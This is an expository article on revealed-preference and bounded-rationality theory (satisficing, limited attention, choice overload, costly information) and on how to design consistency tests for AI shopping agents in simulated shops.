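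This ranking can look like a real preference. Suppose the shop lists the cheapest drives first and the agent wants at least two terabytes. Its choices suggest that it prefers cheaper drives among those that are large enough and more expensive drives among those that are too small. If the shop reverses the sort, both apparent preferences reverse, even though the agent ignores price in both cases.

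In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2011) study people who show different preference orderings in circumstances that don't affect their payoffs. They assume that a cognitive process distorts an underlying preference, and they use these orderings to work back to it. Satisficing is one of the two processes they consider. In the example with three drives, reversing the list changes the inferred ranking from A, C, B to C, A, B. An observer who knows that the agent satisfices can infer that A and C are good enough and B is not, but neither list order reveals that the agent scores C above A.

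Shuffling affects the satisficer differently from the step-limited agent. Each list order gives the satisficer a ranking, so shuffling the list amounts to drawing a ranking at random, as a random utility model requires. In the example, the agent takes A half the time and C half the time from {A, B, C}, as if it drew either the ranking A, C, B or the ranking C, A, B with equal probability. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* that satisficing with fixed preferences is a special case of the random utility model if the distribution of search orders is the same for every menu.

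So in a shuffled shop, the agent that tries to find the best drive fails the test, and the agent that stops at the first acceptable one passes. The first agent stops when it runs out of steps, so removing a drive it rejected lets it inspect another that it wouldn't otherwise have seen. The second agent's choice stays the same because removing a drive it rejected doesn't change which acceptable drive comes first.

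### What the theorem still implies in a sorted shop

*On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* also covers shops that use only some of the possible layouts, which the article calls valid. One direction of the general theorem carries over. If a ranking explains the agent's choices on all valid layouts, the procedure is extensional and inductive on those layouts. (For the inductive part, the parts of a valid layout must be valid too. This holds for sorted lists, since removing the first item leaves a sorted list.)

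For the other direction, the article requires that every menu have a valid layout and that the valid layouts be closed. Closure means that any larger layout built from valid layouts and any further items is also valid. According to the article, sorted lists are closed, which it uses to show that a satisficer's choices on them match a ranking.

The conclusion about the satisficer is correct, as the ranking constructed above shows, but sorted lists don't meet the closure condition as the article defines it. If the shop sorts drives alphabetically, the list containing only B is valid, but adding C to the front gives C, B, which is out of order. Any closed set that contains all the one-item lists contains every list, because we can build any list by adding items to the front.

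Without closure, an agent can be extensional and inductive on sorted lists even though no ranking fits its choices. Suppose it takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and A from {A, B, C}. It is extensional because each menu has only one sorted list, and inductive because A is in direct view on the full list. But its choices from pairs form a cycle. Of the 24 possible patterns of choice with three drives, 16 are inductive on sorted lists, and only six of those match a ranking.

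The proof of the general theorem removed an unchosen option by moving it to the front of the list, which a sorted shop doesn't allow. If the agent takes C from A, B, C, the inductive condition implies that it also takes C from B, C, but not that it takes C from A, C. An observer in a sorted shop therefore has to test alpha directly, by removing options from the middle and the end of the list as well as the front.

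Checking for extensionality is also uninformative in such a shop. The article proves that every possible procedure is extensional on the valid layouts exactly when each menu has only one valid layout.

A rule based purely on position can match the agent's true ranking only if the shop always puts the agent's best option in the position the rule selects. The article's example is a hypothetical search engine that orders pages exactly as its users would, so users who always click the first result get their favourite page every time. The order of the other results makes no difference because nobody clicks on them.

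Sometimes the agent sorts the list itself. Oliva and Zahn note that if sorting and filtering already capture what a buyer wants, the buyer can sensibly take the first result. An AI agent that clicks "sort by price" and buys the first drive has expressed a preference for cheap drives by sorting. If the observer records only the purchase and its position, the agent will seem not to care which drive it buys.

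### Choosing with a small memory

According to an internal American Airlines study from 1981, 53% of travel agents' bookings were for the first flight listed, and almost 92% were for a flight on the first screen. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) cites the study as an example of an order effect and shows how limited memory can cause such effects even when the decision maker can read the whole list.

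Salant models the decision maker as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It starts in a given state and reads the list one item at a time. After each item, it either stops and chooses or moves to a state that depends on its current state and the item. It must choose by the end of the list. Its state is its only memory of earlier items. Salant measures the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

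Satisficing needs only one state, because the agent only has to record that it hasn't stopped yet. Conversely, any automaton with one state satisfices. It can't store earlier items, so it can only choose the current one, and the items that make it stop are in effect the good-enough ones.

An agent that chooses by a strict ranking of n options needs n − 1 states. It needs a state to remember each option that could be the best so far, except the top-ranked one, because it can stop as soon as it sees that option. With ten drives, a maximiser needs nine states.

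Salant proves that a rule for choosing among n options needs at least n − 1 states to avoid order effects, even on lists of two. Suppose an agent makes the same choice from any two options in either order. At most one option can make it stop immediately when it comes first, because if both x and y did, the agent would choose x from the list x, y and y from the list y, x. Each of the other options must lead to a different state. If a and b led to the same state and the agent chose a from the list a, b, then reading b in that state would make it choose a, so it would also choose a from the list b, b, which doesn't contain a. The agent therefore needs at least n − 1 states.

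Rules that ignore order but don't match any ranking, such as the traveller's rule of striking out inferior resorts before choosing, need more than n − 1 states. By this measure, maximising a ranking is the simplest way to choose without being influenced by order.

A step limit does not make a rule simpler in this sense. Taking the best of the first two items needs n states, one more than full maximisation, because the automaton must track whether it has already read an item. For an AI agent, the software that enforces the limit usually does this counting.

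Salant then asks which rule gives an agent with only K states the best average result, if each item in the list is an independent random draw and the list has a constant chance of ending after each item. The best rule is a form of satisficing in which the threshold for stopping rises as the agent moves through the list. The agent picks K − 1 options to remember. Each time it sees one of these that is better than the option it has stored, it stores the new one and raises the threshold. If the list ends, it takes the better of the stored option and the last item.

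For example, suppose there are ten drives, worth 1 to 10 points. Each draw is equally likely to produce any of them, and the list has a one in ten chance of ending after each draw. For an agent with two states, the best rule works out as follows:

- Until it sees the drive worth 8, the agent stops at a 9 or a 10 and passes over everything else.
- Once it has seen the 8, it remembers it and stops only at a 10.
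- If the list ends first, it takes the last drive, or the 8 if it has seen the 8 and the last drive is worse.

This agent averages 8.32 points, compared with 8.07 for the best one-state rule and 8.69 for a full maximiser with nine states. Its small memory lowers its score only a little, but its choices depend on the order of the list. From the list 8, 9, 1 it takes the 8, because it passes over the 9 to wait for a 10. If the 9 is moved to the front, the agent takes it, which Salant calls a primacy effect. The agent also takes the 9 if it is moved to the end, which is a recency effect.

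Removing the 1 also leads the agent to take the 9. So if the shop always lists these drives in the order 8, 9, 1, the agent violates alpha, just as the step-limited agent did. Shuffling doesn't help here either. The agent then violates regularity, because it takes the 8 in one of the six orders of the three drives but never when only the 8 and the 9 are on offer. Salant compares the harm from a longer list to choice overload, the finding that people sometimes choose worse when they have more options.

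A default option can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent has one state and can always fall back on a drive worth 8. Its best threshold is about 9.1 points, so it passes over a 9 unless the 9 is the last item. If it passes over a 9, no 10 turns up, and the last drive is worth 8 or less, the agent keeps its default. An observer would conclude that it prefers the default to the 9, but it passed over the 9 only because it was waiting for a 10.

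Salant notes that finding the next option or working out which options are feasible may also take effort, which the number of states doesn't measure. And an AI agent needs little memory for states in this sense. Ten bits are enough to record which of a thousand drives is the best so far, and an agent can simply write down the drive's name. Salant's results are more relevant to an agent whose software discards earlier pages without keeping notes, or to one that could keep track of the best option but doesn't.

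*Complexity and Procedural Choice* tested the automaton approach by giving people simple tasks in which the best strategy required a moderately complex procedure. Most participants used simpler procedures with fewer states, and often got worse results. When a computer tracked and organised past events for them, they switched to the most complex procedures, which were optimal. A tester could give an AI agent a running record of the best option so far. If its order effects then disappear, they probably came from how it kept track of the options.

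## When the observer knows the constraint only in part

An observer who knows that the agent can inspect only two drives can work out which drives it compared. People who test someone else's agent often know less. They may know that the agent has a step limit but not what the limit is, or see its purchases but not the pages it opened. The options an agent takes into account form its consideration set, a term economists borrowed from marketing research. The classical tests assume that this set is the whole menu. If it can be smaller, what an observer can infer about the agent's ranking depends on what they assume about the options it ignored.

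### Any ranking fits if the agent may have ignored anything

If the observer assumes only that the agent considered some part of the menu and took the best option in it, every choice function fits every ranking. The agent may have considered only the option it took, which is the best in a set of one under any ranking. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, credit the point to Daniel Hausman. Even choices that fit the ranking a, b, c perfectly also fit c, b, a if the agent overlooks enough options.

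In *Rationalization*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) reach the same result for psychological constraints that an observer can't see. One of their examples is a manager who would gain from fraud but can't find a way to justify it. If such constraints can rule out any option on any menu, they can explain every choice, whatever the manager prefers. A hidden instruction in an AI agent's prompt, such as a rule against certain sellers, could have the same effect.

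*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) instead lets the agent consider every option on the menu but switch between rankings from one menu to the next. It shows that N − 1 rankings can explain any choice function on N options. We pick an option b that the agent does not take from the full menu and, for every other option a, write down a ranking with a first and b second. If the agent takes a from some menu, the ranking headed by a explains the choice. If it takes b, the menu is not the full one, so some option x is missing. The ranking headed by x then explains the choice, because b is the highest-ranked option available.

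Kalai and colleagues suggest finding the smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices. An explanation is less informative the more rankings it needs. If someone always takes the second-best of ten options, explaining their choices takes only four rankings, but as the number of options N grows, almost all choice functions need the maximum of N − 1.

The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices can mislead when the agent sees only part of the menu. The step-limited agent ranks C over B over A but can inspect only the first two drives on an alphabetical list. It therefore takes B from the full menu and from {A, B}, and C from the other two pairs. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, one with B first and one with C first, although the agent has only one. If a recruiter hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants, explaining the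 hires takes as many rankings as there are fields. The same is true of an agent that opens the largest product category and buys the best drive there.

A hidden sequence of decisions is just as flexible. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) prove that for every choice function, there is a decision tree that fits it. Each branching point in the tree has its own ranking of the options, and whoever decides there anticipates the later decisions. Removing an option from the menu cuts off the branches that lead to it.

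Even a tree with two decisions can produce a cycle. Suppose one component of a shopping agent chooses between b and c, and prefers b. A second component compares that choice with a, and ranks c first, a second and b third. When all three are on offer, the first component passes b to the second, which takes a. If b sells out, the first component passes c to the second, which takes c. The agent as a whole takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, although each component has a consistent ranking.

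Bossert and Sprumont let the same option appear at the end of several branches. If each option can appear only once, as Xu and Zhou assumed in 2007, a tree can't produce some choice functions, including the step-limited agent's. Drive C beats both other drives in pairs, so it would win every comparison on its way up such a tree, yet the agent takes B from the full menu. Without that restriction, choice frequencies can't rule out a hidden tree either, because Li and Tang (2017) prove in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* that hidden trees with random preferences can produce any pattern of frequencies, including violations of regularity.

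### If unnoticed options make no difference

Masatlioglu and colleagues show that one restriction on consideration sets is enough to recover part of the agent's ranking. They assume that removing an option the agent doesn't notice doesn't change what the agent considers. If Γ(S) is the part of menu S that the agent considers, and y is on the menu but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S \ {y}) = Γ(S). They call a Γ with this property an attention filter. The agent chooses the highest-ranked option in Γ(S).

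Under this assumption, a violation of alpha becomes evidence about the ranking. Suppose the agent takes x from a menu but takes something else once y is gone. If it hadn't noticed y, removing y wouldn't have changed the options it considered, and it would have taken x again. So it must have noticed y, and since it took x, it ranks x above y. These comparisons can be chained, so if the data show x above y and y above z, then x is also above z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the data reveal nothing beyond these chains. When no chain connects two options, the data are consistent with either one ranking higher.

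Many simple ways of narrowing down a menu are attention filters. An agent might look only at the first page of results, the three cheapest products, the first few items in a fixed order, or the largest category. An agent that decides rationally which options are worth inspecting also uses an attention filter, because any option worth inspecting after an ignored one disappears was already worth inspecting before.

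The step-limited agent meets the assumption too. It takes B from all three drives but switches to C when A is removed, so it must have noticed A and must rank B above A. Removing C doesn't change its choice, and the data reveal nothing more about its ranking. C could still be first, second or last. If C ranks last, the agent must notice both A and B when it has all three drives, but overlook the other drive whenever C is one of only two. This would be an odd way to browse, but an attention filter allows it.

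An observer who knows about the two-item limit recovers the whole ranking, because the agent inspects both drives in every pair. The observer only needs to know that the agent always considers at least two options. If the observer assumes this but the limit is actually one, they infer the agent's ranking in reverse.

An observer can learn more from a longer list. Suppose a shop lists ten drives from worst to best, and the agent can inspect only two. When offered the tenth drive and any two of the first nine, the agent takes the better of those two. If the worse one is removed, the agent reaches the tenth drive and takes that instead. The observer can therefore rank the first nine drives correctly, but can't place the tenth, because the agent never takes it from a menu of three or more.

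When the choices satisfy alpha, an observer who assumes an attention filter can infer nothing about the ranking. Sometimes this is the right conclusion, as with a satisficer in a sorted shop. An observer using the classical method would infer that the satisficer prefers whichever good-enough drive is listed first, while one who allows for limited attention would not infer any preference.

Masatlioglu and colleagues also give an example in which their method and one that looks more cautious reach opposite conclusions. A supermarket sells four products, and a customer visits only the first aisle, which holds two. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them. It fills any remaining space with x first and then t, but x and y are too bulky to share an aisle. The customer ranks t first, then x, z and y. She never takes x while y is in stock, and she takes y when only x and y are for sale. Bernheim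 and Rangel's rule for judging welfare, which makes no assumption about how people choose, therefore wrongly ranks y above x.

The attention filter gives the right answer. The customer takes z from all four products, x once y is removed, and t once z is removed as well. The first switch shows that she ranks z above y, and the second shows that she ranks x above z, so she ranks x above y.

The assumption can also be tested, since the comparisons it yields must not form a cycle. Suppose an agent makes these choices:

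- It takes a from {a, b, c} but c from {a, c}, so it ranks a above b.
- It takes b from {a, b, d} but d from {b, d}, so it ranks b above a.

No ranking and attention filter can explain both. PrefGraph's *Limited Attention*, a page of software documentation, describes a ready-made function for this test, which needs at least four options to find a violation. With three, only removals from the full menu are informative, so every comparison has the same winner and a cycle is impossible. With four, more than a third of all possible patterns of choice still pass, compared with one in 864 for a single ranking with full attention.

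Whether an AI agent meets the assumption depends on whether options it hasn't read affect which ones it reads. An agent that always reads the first page of a fixed list meets it. An agent that adds a price filter when the page shows "312 results" but reads everything when it shows "12 results" breaks it, because removing products it never saw can change which ones it considers. Masatlioglu and colleagues make an exception for such cases, in which the menu conveys information. An agent that samples the first, middle and last items of a list also breaks the assumption, because removing an item it skipped can change which one is in the middle.

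It is less clear what "unnoticed" means when a language model has the whole menu in its context. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy d makes a chooser switch from x to y. The attention filter can explain this if the chooser notices y only when d is present. The choices then show that y ranks above d, but not how x and y rank against each other. Another explanation, which Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the decoy gives the chooser a reason to pick y. If a language model switches for that reason, it may have considered every option all along.

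### If longer menus hide options

*When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) studies choosers who can end up worse off with more options, an effect known as choice overload. It assumes that someone who notices a product on a crowded shelf would also notice it on a less crowded one. Suppose an agent takes y from a large menu, and takes x from a smaller menu that still contains y. It noticed y on the large menu, so it must also have noticed y on the small one. Since it took x there, it ranks x above y.

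This implies that the step-limited agent ranks C above B, because it takes B from all three drives and C from {B, C}. The attention filter implied only that it ranks B above A. A step limit applied to a fixed list satisfies both assumptions, so an observer who accepts both recovers the whole ranking without knowing the limit.

The two assumptions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe someone who takes an option from the full menu but never from a pair. In the drives example, the agent takes C from {A, B, C}, but takes A over B, A over C, and B over C.

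| Agent | Choice from {A, B, C} | Choices from {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | Attention filter implies | Choice overload implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-limited | B | B, C, C | B above A | C above B |
| Takes C only from the full menu | C | A, A, B | C above A and B | A and B above C |

For the second agent, C is the best drive under the attention filter and the worst under choice overload. The attention filter suggests an agent that searches harder when a decision is difficult. If it sees both A and B and can't easily choose between them, it keeps looking and finds C, which is hard to find but better than either. If it sees only A or only B, it doesn't keep looking. Choice overload suggests an agent that chooses well from pairs but overlooks A and B on the longer menu and settles for C.

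Both accounts are plausible for AI agents. An agent that can run extra searches may fit the first, while one that loses track of earlier products as its context fills may fit the second. The observer can't tell from the purchases alone which account applies, and so needs other evidence about how the agent searches.

Cherepanov and colleagues reason differently from Lleras and colleagues but reach the same formal condition. The condition is that if people can justify choosing an option from a long list, they can also justify choosing it from a shorter list that contains it. This fails for a guest who is too polite to take the most comfortable chair. The guest can justify taking the second most comfortable chair only while the best one is there. An agent instructed never to buy the most expensive product on the page would break the condition in the same way.

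### When attention varies between runs

If an agent's consideration set changes from run to run, the observer has to work with choice frequencies. Cattaneo, Ma, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov proposed a random version of the attention filter in 2020. As Vu (2025) restates it in *Random Collection*, their condition is that removing an option never makes the agent less likely to consider any particular set that doesn't contain that option.

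Suppose the agent takes a less often when b is removed. Consideration sets without b are at least as likely as before, so they can't explain the drop. The agent must sometimes have taken a when it was considering both a and b, which means it ranks a above b.

The later paper *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) develops a random version of choice overload, in which the probability of noticing an option never rises when the menu grows. If the agent takes *a* more often after options are added to the menu {*a*, *b*}, it must rank *b* above *a*. If it ranked *a* higher, it would take *a* from the pair whenever it noticed *a*, and it would notice *a* there at least as often as on the larger menu.

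The agent described earlier violates regularity because adding c to {a, b} raises a's share from 45% to 55%. Under the random attention filter, its choices show that it ranks a above c, because removing c lowers a's share. Under attention overload, the same choices show that it ranks b above a.

Both assumptions hold for the step-limited agent when the shop shuffles its list. The agent takes B in a third of runs when all three drives are on offer, but never when only B and C are. The first rule therefore implies that it ranks B above A, and the second that it ranks C above B. Shuffling makes the agent violate regularity, and that violation lets an observer recover its ranking.

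Some models of random attention make stricter assumptions. In Manzini and Mariotti's 2014 model, the agent notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu. A step limit violates this assumption. If an agent can inspect only three drives from a shuffled list, it notices each drive in 30% of runs when the list has ten drives and in 75% when it has four.

Attention overload also gives a direct test of a proposed ranking, such as the one a developer intended. Whenever an option a appears in two menus, one inside the other, the agent must not take a from the larger menu more often than it takes a, or something ranked above a, from the smaller one. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that a ranking is compatible with the frequencies exactly when it passes this check for all the menus in the data. For the shuffled agent, every ranking with B above C fails, because the agent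 takes B from the full menu in a third of runs but never takes it from {B, C}, where B would be the higher-ranked option.

Cattaneo and colleagues also study lists, with three further assumptions: if the agent considers an option, it also considers everything listed before it; if it notices an option on a large menu, it would also notice that option on a smaller one; and if a menu has only two options, it considers both. The first is reasonable for an agent that reads straight down a page, but not for one that jumps to a product by name. The third fails for an agent that buys the first acceptable product without reading further.

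### When some menus are missing

The attention-filter results assume that the observer has seen a choice from every menu. Five options make 26 menus of two or more, and fifteen make 32,752. Missing menus matter little when the agent considers every available option and follows a single ranking, because any ranking that fits the observed choices also predicts a choice from every other menu.

de Clippel and Rozen (2012), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, show that this doesn't carry over to limited attention. A ranking and consideration sets can fit every observed choice even though no choice from some unobserved menu would be consistent with them. In their example there are five options and six observed menus:

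| Menu | {a, d} | {d, e} | {a, b, c} | {a, c, d} | {b, c, d} | {b, d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | d | e | c | a | b | d |

Removing c from {a, c, d} changes the choice from a to d, so the agent ranks a above c. Removing b from {b, d, e} changes the choice from d to e, so the agent ranks d above b.

The attention filter makes conflicting predictions about {b, c}, which is not among the six menus. From {a, b, c} the agent takes c, although it ranks a higher, so it must have overlooked a. Removing a would then change nothing, and the agent should take c from {b, c}. But from {b, c, d} it takes b, although it ranks d higher, so it must have overlooked d. Removing d would change nothing either, and the agent should take b from {b, c}. It can't take both, so the attention filter fails.

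A tester who looked for consideration sets only for the six observed menus would miss this and conclude that the agent has a stable ranking with limited attention. De Clippel and Rozen note that earlier work on limited data had this problem, and provide tests that account for the unobserved menus.

Masatlioglu and colleagues state the assumption for removing one option at a time, so some sets of menus are also too sparse to test it. If every pair of nested menus in the data differs by at least two options, the assumption never applies. De Clippel and Rozen therefore use a version in which removing several unnoticed options at once also leaves the consideration set unchanged.

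### If the agent misreads the menu

All these models assume that the agent chooses something on the menu. A language model may instead recommend a discontinued drive or a product the shop has never sold. Kops and Tsakas allow for this in their model of an AI adviser. The adviser reads menu S as some set I(S) and takes the best option in I(S), even if that option isn't in S. Their basic restriction is that adding options to a menu never removes any from the adviser's reading of it.

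Any option the adviser chooses from a small menu therefore remains under consideration in any larger menu that contains the small one. If the adviser chooses y from the small menu and x from the larger one, it ranks x above y. Kops and Tsakas prove that their model fits an adviser's choices exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle.

This is close to the reverse of choice overload, because options never drop out of view as the menu grows. The step-limited agent doesn't fit, because its choices imply contradictory rankings. It takes C from {B, C} and B from all three drives, which implies that it ranks B above C. But it also takes B when B is the only drive and C from {B, C}, which implies that it ranks C above B.

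The model rules out limited attention if the agent considers only options on the menu. Such an agent must read a menu with one option correctly. Its reading of any larger menu has to include everything it reads on the smaller menus inside it, so it considers every option. Kops and Tsakas prove that its choices then satisfy the weak axiom. If they drop the restriction on how its reading grows but still require it to consider only options on the menu, its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, just as with unrestricted consideration sets.

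They also study a stricter version, in which one reading contains another only if the first menu contains the second. The only mistake this allows is a consistent mix-up of options. Suppose an adviser ranks x above y and y above z, but reads x as y, y as z, and z as x. Offered {y, z}, it reads {z, x} and recommends x, which isn't available. An observer can uncover the mix-up by offering each option alone, and can then recover the whole ranking.

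Kops and Tsakas argue that training should teach an AI system basic relations of containment, for instance that a paper in the economics literature also belongs to the social science literature. They suggest that I(S) could also represent a retrieval step, in which the system looks up material before it answers. But many retrieval systems return a fixed number of the closest matches. If a shop adds ten drives that match the query better, those drives can displace all the earlier results. The adviser then no longer reads options that it read when the menu was smaller, so the model no longer applies.

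### Testing for hidden information costs

An agent may also see every option but know too little about each one, because reading all the reviews uses tokens and steps. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, starts from Block and Marschak's 1960 observation that standard choice data reflect both what people want and what they perceive, without distinguishing them. To separate the two, the observer needs to know facts about the options that the agent has to discover.

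Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* presents a test of whether a chooser's mistakes are consistent with weighing the value of information against some unknown cost of acquiring it. The test uses data on how often the chooser takes each action in each possible state of the world.

For example, suppose one of two drives is faulty, with equal probability, and the agent can read reviews before it picks one. Picking the working drive earns 1 point in one task and 10 points in another. Suppose also that the agent is equally accurate whichever drive is faulty. Its choices must then meet two conditions:

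- In each task, it picks the working drive at least half the time. Otherwise, it would score higher by reading the same reviews and picking the other drive.
- It is at least as accurate in the 10-point task as in the 1-point task. Otherwise, it could raise its total score at no extra cost by swapping how carefully it reads in the two tasks.

If both conditions hold, some cost of reading can explain the mistakes, but the data only give a range for it. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time in the 1-point task and 90% of the time in the 10-point task. Reading more carefully would have gained it 0.3 points on average in the first task, but it chose not to. In the second task it did read carefully, which gained it 3 points on average. The extra cost of careful reading must therefore be between 0.3 and 3 points. In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people doing simple tasks adjusted their attention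 to incentives as the theory predicts.

Caplin, Martin and Marx applied this approach to machine learning in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022). They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and varied how heavily the training penalised different errors. One hypothesis was that training selects the best strategy from a fixed set, with no drawback to using a more informative one. In the example with two drives, this would mean equal accuracy in both tasks, because higher accuracy earns more points in each. The network's predictions departed systematically from this hypothesis, changing with the penalties as a person's might if learning took effort.

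In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Jain and Krishnamurthy found that an individual language-model agent met the conditions for maximising a utility function with costly attention.

These tests require the observer to know how much each outcome is worth to the agent. That is a reasonable assumption for a network during training, where the penalties for errors determine what it learns. It is more doubtful for a shopping agent whose prompt says that a mistake loses it ten points, since its behaviour may not depend on those points. If the agent fails, the observer can't tell whether it handles information badly or is pursuing something else. If it passes, its mistakes fit the payoffs the observer assumed, but other payoffs, combined with other constraints, might fit them too.

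## Designing a test for an AI agent

A tester who builds the shop an agent buys from sets the agent's constraints, chooses the menus and can log every page the agent opens. This removes much of the guesswork about constraints that an observer who sees only purchases would face. The tester still has several decisions to make before the first session, and the hardest is what counts as the same option.

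### What counts as the same option

Alpha makes sense only if a drive on a large menu is the same option as that drive on a smaller one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell two of his examples:

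- A fruit tray reaches a guest at a party. If it holds several pears and one apple, he takes a pear, because taking the only apple would be rude. If there is a second apple, he takes an apple.
- A man invites a woman he has just met for coffee, and she accepts rather than go home. If he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, she goes home.

Both people violate alpha, and neither seems irrational. A second apple makes it polite for the guest to take one. The woman learns something about the man from the extra offer, and so about what coffee with him would be like.

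AI agents can run into both problems. If the prompt includes a rule against buying the cheapest drive on the page, which drive the rule excludes depends on what else is listed. If a shop also stocks expensive server drives, an agent may take the shop for a specialist and trust a brand it would otherwise have passed over.

The usual reply to Sen is to describe the options more finely. "The only apple" and "one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest no longer contradicts himself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this reply into a general method. For each option x, the analyst specifies which menus are equivalent for the purpose of choosing x. Taking an apple from a tray with two apples may be equivalent to taking one from a tray with three, but not to taking the only one. Each new option is x paired with a class of equivalent menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that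 choices that satisfied alpha under the old description still satisfy it under the new one, while choices that violated it may now satisfy it.

If the analyst treats no two menus as equivalent, every agent passes the test, even one that picks at random. Each option is then defined as "x, taken from menu A" and appears only on that menu. No menu contains another, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a violation of consistency becomes logically impossible.

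Bossert and Suzumura proposed a more limited fix in 2009, which is to remove the options that a social norm forbids from each menu and test the choices among the rest. This works for the guest with the apple, but it assumes that the chooser never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango anyway.

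They also concede that redescription doesn't answer Sen. I think any tester will face the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide which menus are equivalent, and that depends on what the agent is trying to do.

The safest course is to list, before the first session, the features that matter for the task, such as capacity, price, seller and delivery date. A tester who adds features after seeing the violations can explain away any of them. The list should leave out position on the page. If "drive a in first place" and "drive a in third place" count as different options, an agent whose choice changes with position will still pass as extensional.

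The tester can also try to prevent the menu from giving the agent new information. A commenter on the forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests first telling people about a whole set of options and then offering menus drawn only from that set. For an agent, this means showing it the catalogue in advance and explaining that the shop picks each day's stock at random. This deals with the woman's case but not that of the polite guest, who learns nothing new from the second apple. It also gives a browsing agent information it would normally have to search for, so it is better for testing how the agent ranks options than how it searches for them.

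The test also has to keep the chooser the same. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that a model should make the same choices when playing a retiree as when playing a student.

### Menus, layouts and step limits

Four drives, a, b, c and d, form 11 menus of two or more: six pairs, four triples and the full set. Suppose the tester shows each menu in two formats, all drives on one page or one drive per page, and in two orders, a to d or the reverse. This makes four layouts. The tester also limits the agent to opening two, three or four pages, and the agent may buy any drive it has seen. With 30 repeats of every combination, the test takes 11 × 4 × 3 × 30 = 3,960 sessions.

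| Comparison | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A menu and the smaller menus inside it | Layout and limit | Alpha, or regularity if choices vary |
| One order and its reverse | Menu, format and limit | Extensionality: whether order matters |
| A single page and one drive per page | Menu, order and a limit of four | Extensionality: whether paging matters |
| A paged list, and the same list with its first drive and one page of the limit removed | Format and order | The inductive condition |
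| Limits of two, three and four pages | Menu and layout | Whether the limit changes the choice |

For example, suppose the agent sees the paged list a, b, c, d and may open four pages. If it is inductive, it chooses either a or whatever it would choose from the list b, c, d with a limit of three pages. The limit is three because looking at a uses up one page.

Alpha is easiest to interpret when the limit is four, since a lower limit can make even an agent with a stable ranking violate alpha. The single-page format is a useful control because one page shows every option, whatever the limit. If the agent still chooses differently when its instructions mention a limit of two, it is reacting to the instruction and not to a shortage of options.

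Two orders can show that an agent isn't extensional, but they can miss some position rules. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle drive where it was, so an agent that always takes the middle of three makes the same choice both times. No other pair of orders avoids the problem, because only a full reversal swaps the positions in every pair, and it never moves the middle of a triple. Adding a third order, such as b, a, d, c, shows that this agent's choice depends on position.

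Some sessions will end without a purchase. If the tester discards them, the agent may look more decisive than it was. The tester can instead treat "buy nothing" as an option that is always available. Menus with a single drive then become informative too, which brings the total to 15 menus and 5,400 sessions.

Each session should start with an empty context, so that the agent can't remember its earlier purchases and try to match or vary them. It also helps to run the sessions in random order on one fixed version of the model. Otherwise, an update halfway through could look like an effect of whichever layout came last.

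### Recording how the agent reached its choice

A final choice doesn't show whether the agent rejected the other options or never noticed them. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes as they think. Someone who switches from y to x evidently knows about both, so the switch is better evidence of a preference than a final choice alone. Caplin and Dean work out exactly when such data fit a search through the options one at a time, and when they fit a search that stops at a good-enough option.

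*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) applied the idea in an experiment with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a series of three or seven additions and subtractions, so the researchers knew its value but the students had to calculate it. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. In an ordinary version of the task, students missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds. With 40 options and seven operations in each, they missed it in 65%.

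In the choice-process version, students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The computer paid them according to what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. They therefore had a reason to keep their selection on the best option they had found so far.

If people search one option at a time and understand each before moving on, every switch should be to a more valuable option. Almost 70% of the 76 students did this in more than nine in ten of their switches. Students made much worse final choices from larger sets, but the size of the set made no difference to how often they switched to a better option. Most also followed a stopping rule close to satisficing, with a threshold that rose from about $9.50 for ten simple options to about $15.50 for forty.

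A shop for agents can copy this design. The tester gives the agent a cart that holds one drive, lets it swap the drive at any time, and warns it that the shop may close after any action and sell it whatever is in the cart. The log then shows the agent's provisional choices in order. ABxLab ends the session when the agent puts its first product in the cart, so the tester would have to change that.

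The recording method can change behaviour. A student has less reason to keep looking once the moment that determines payment may have passed. With 40 options and long sums, Caplin and colleagues found that 81% of choices missed the best option in the choice-process version, compared with 65% in the ordinary one. An agent that has to keep its cart up to date may likewise search less, or it may keep better track of its favourite. Some sessions should therefore run without the cart rule, for comparison. Unlike the students, the agent is not paid according to its current selection, so its cart may not always hold the drive it would buy.

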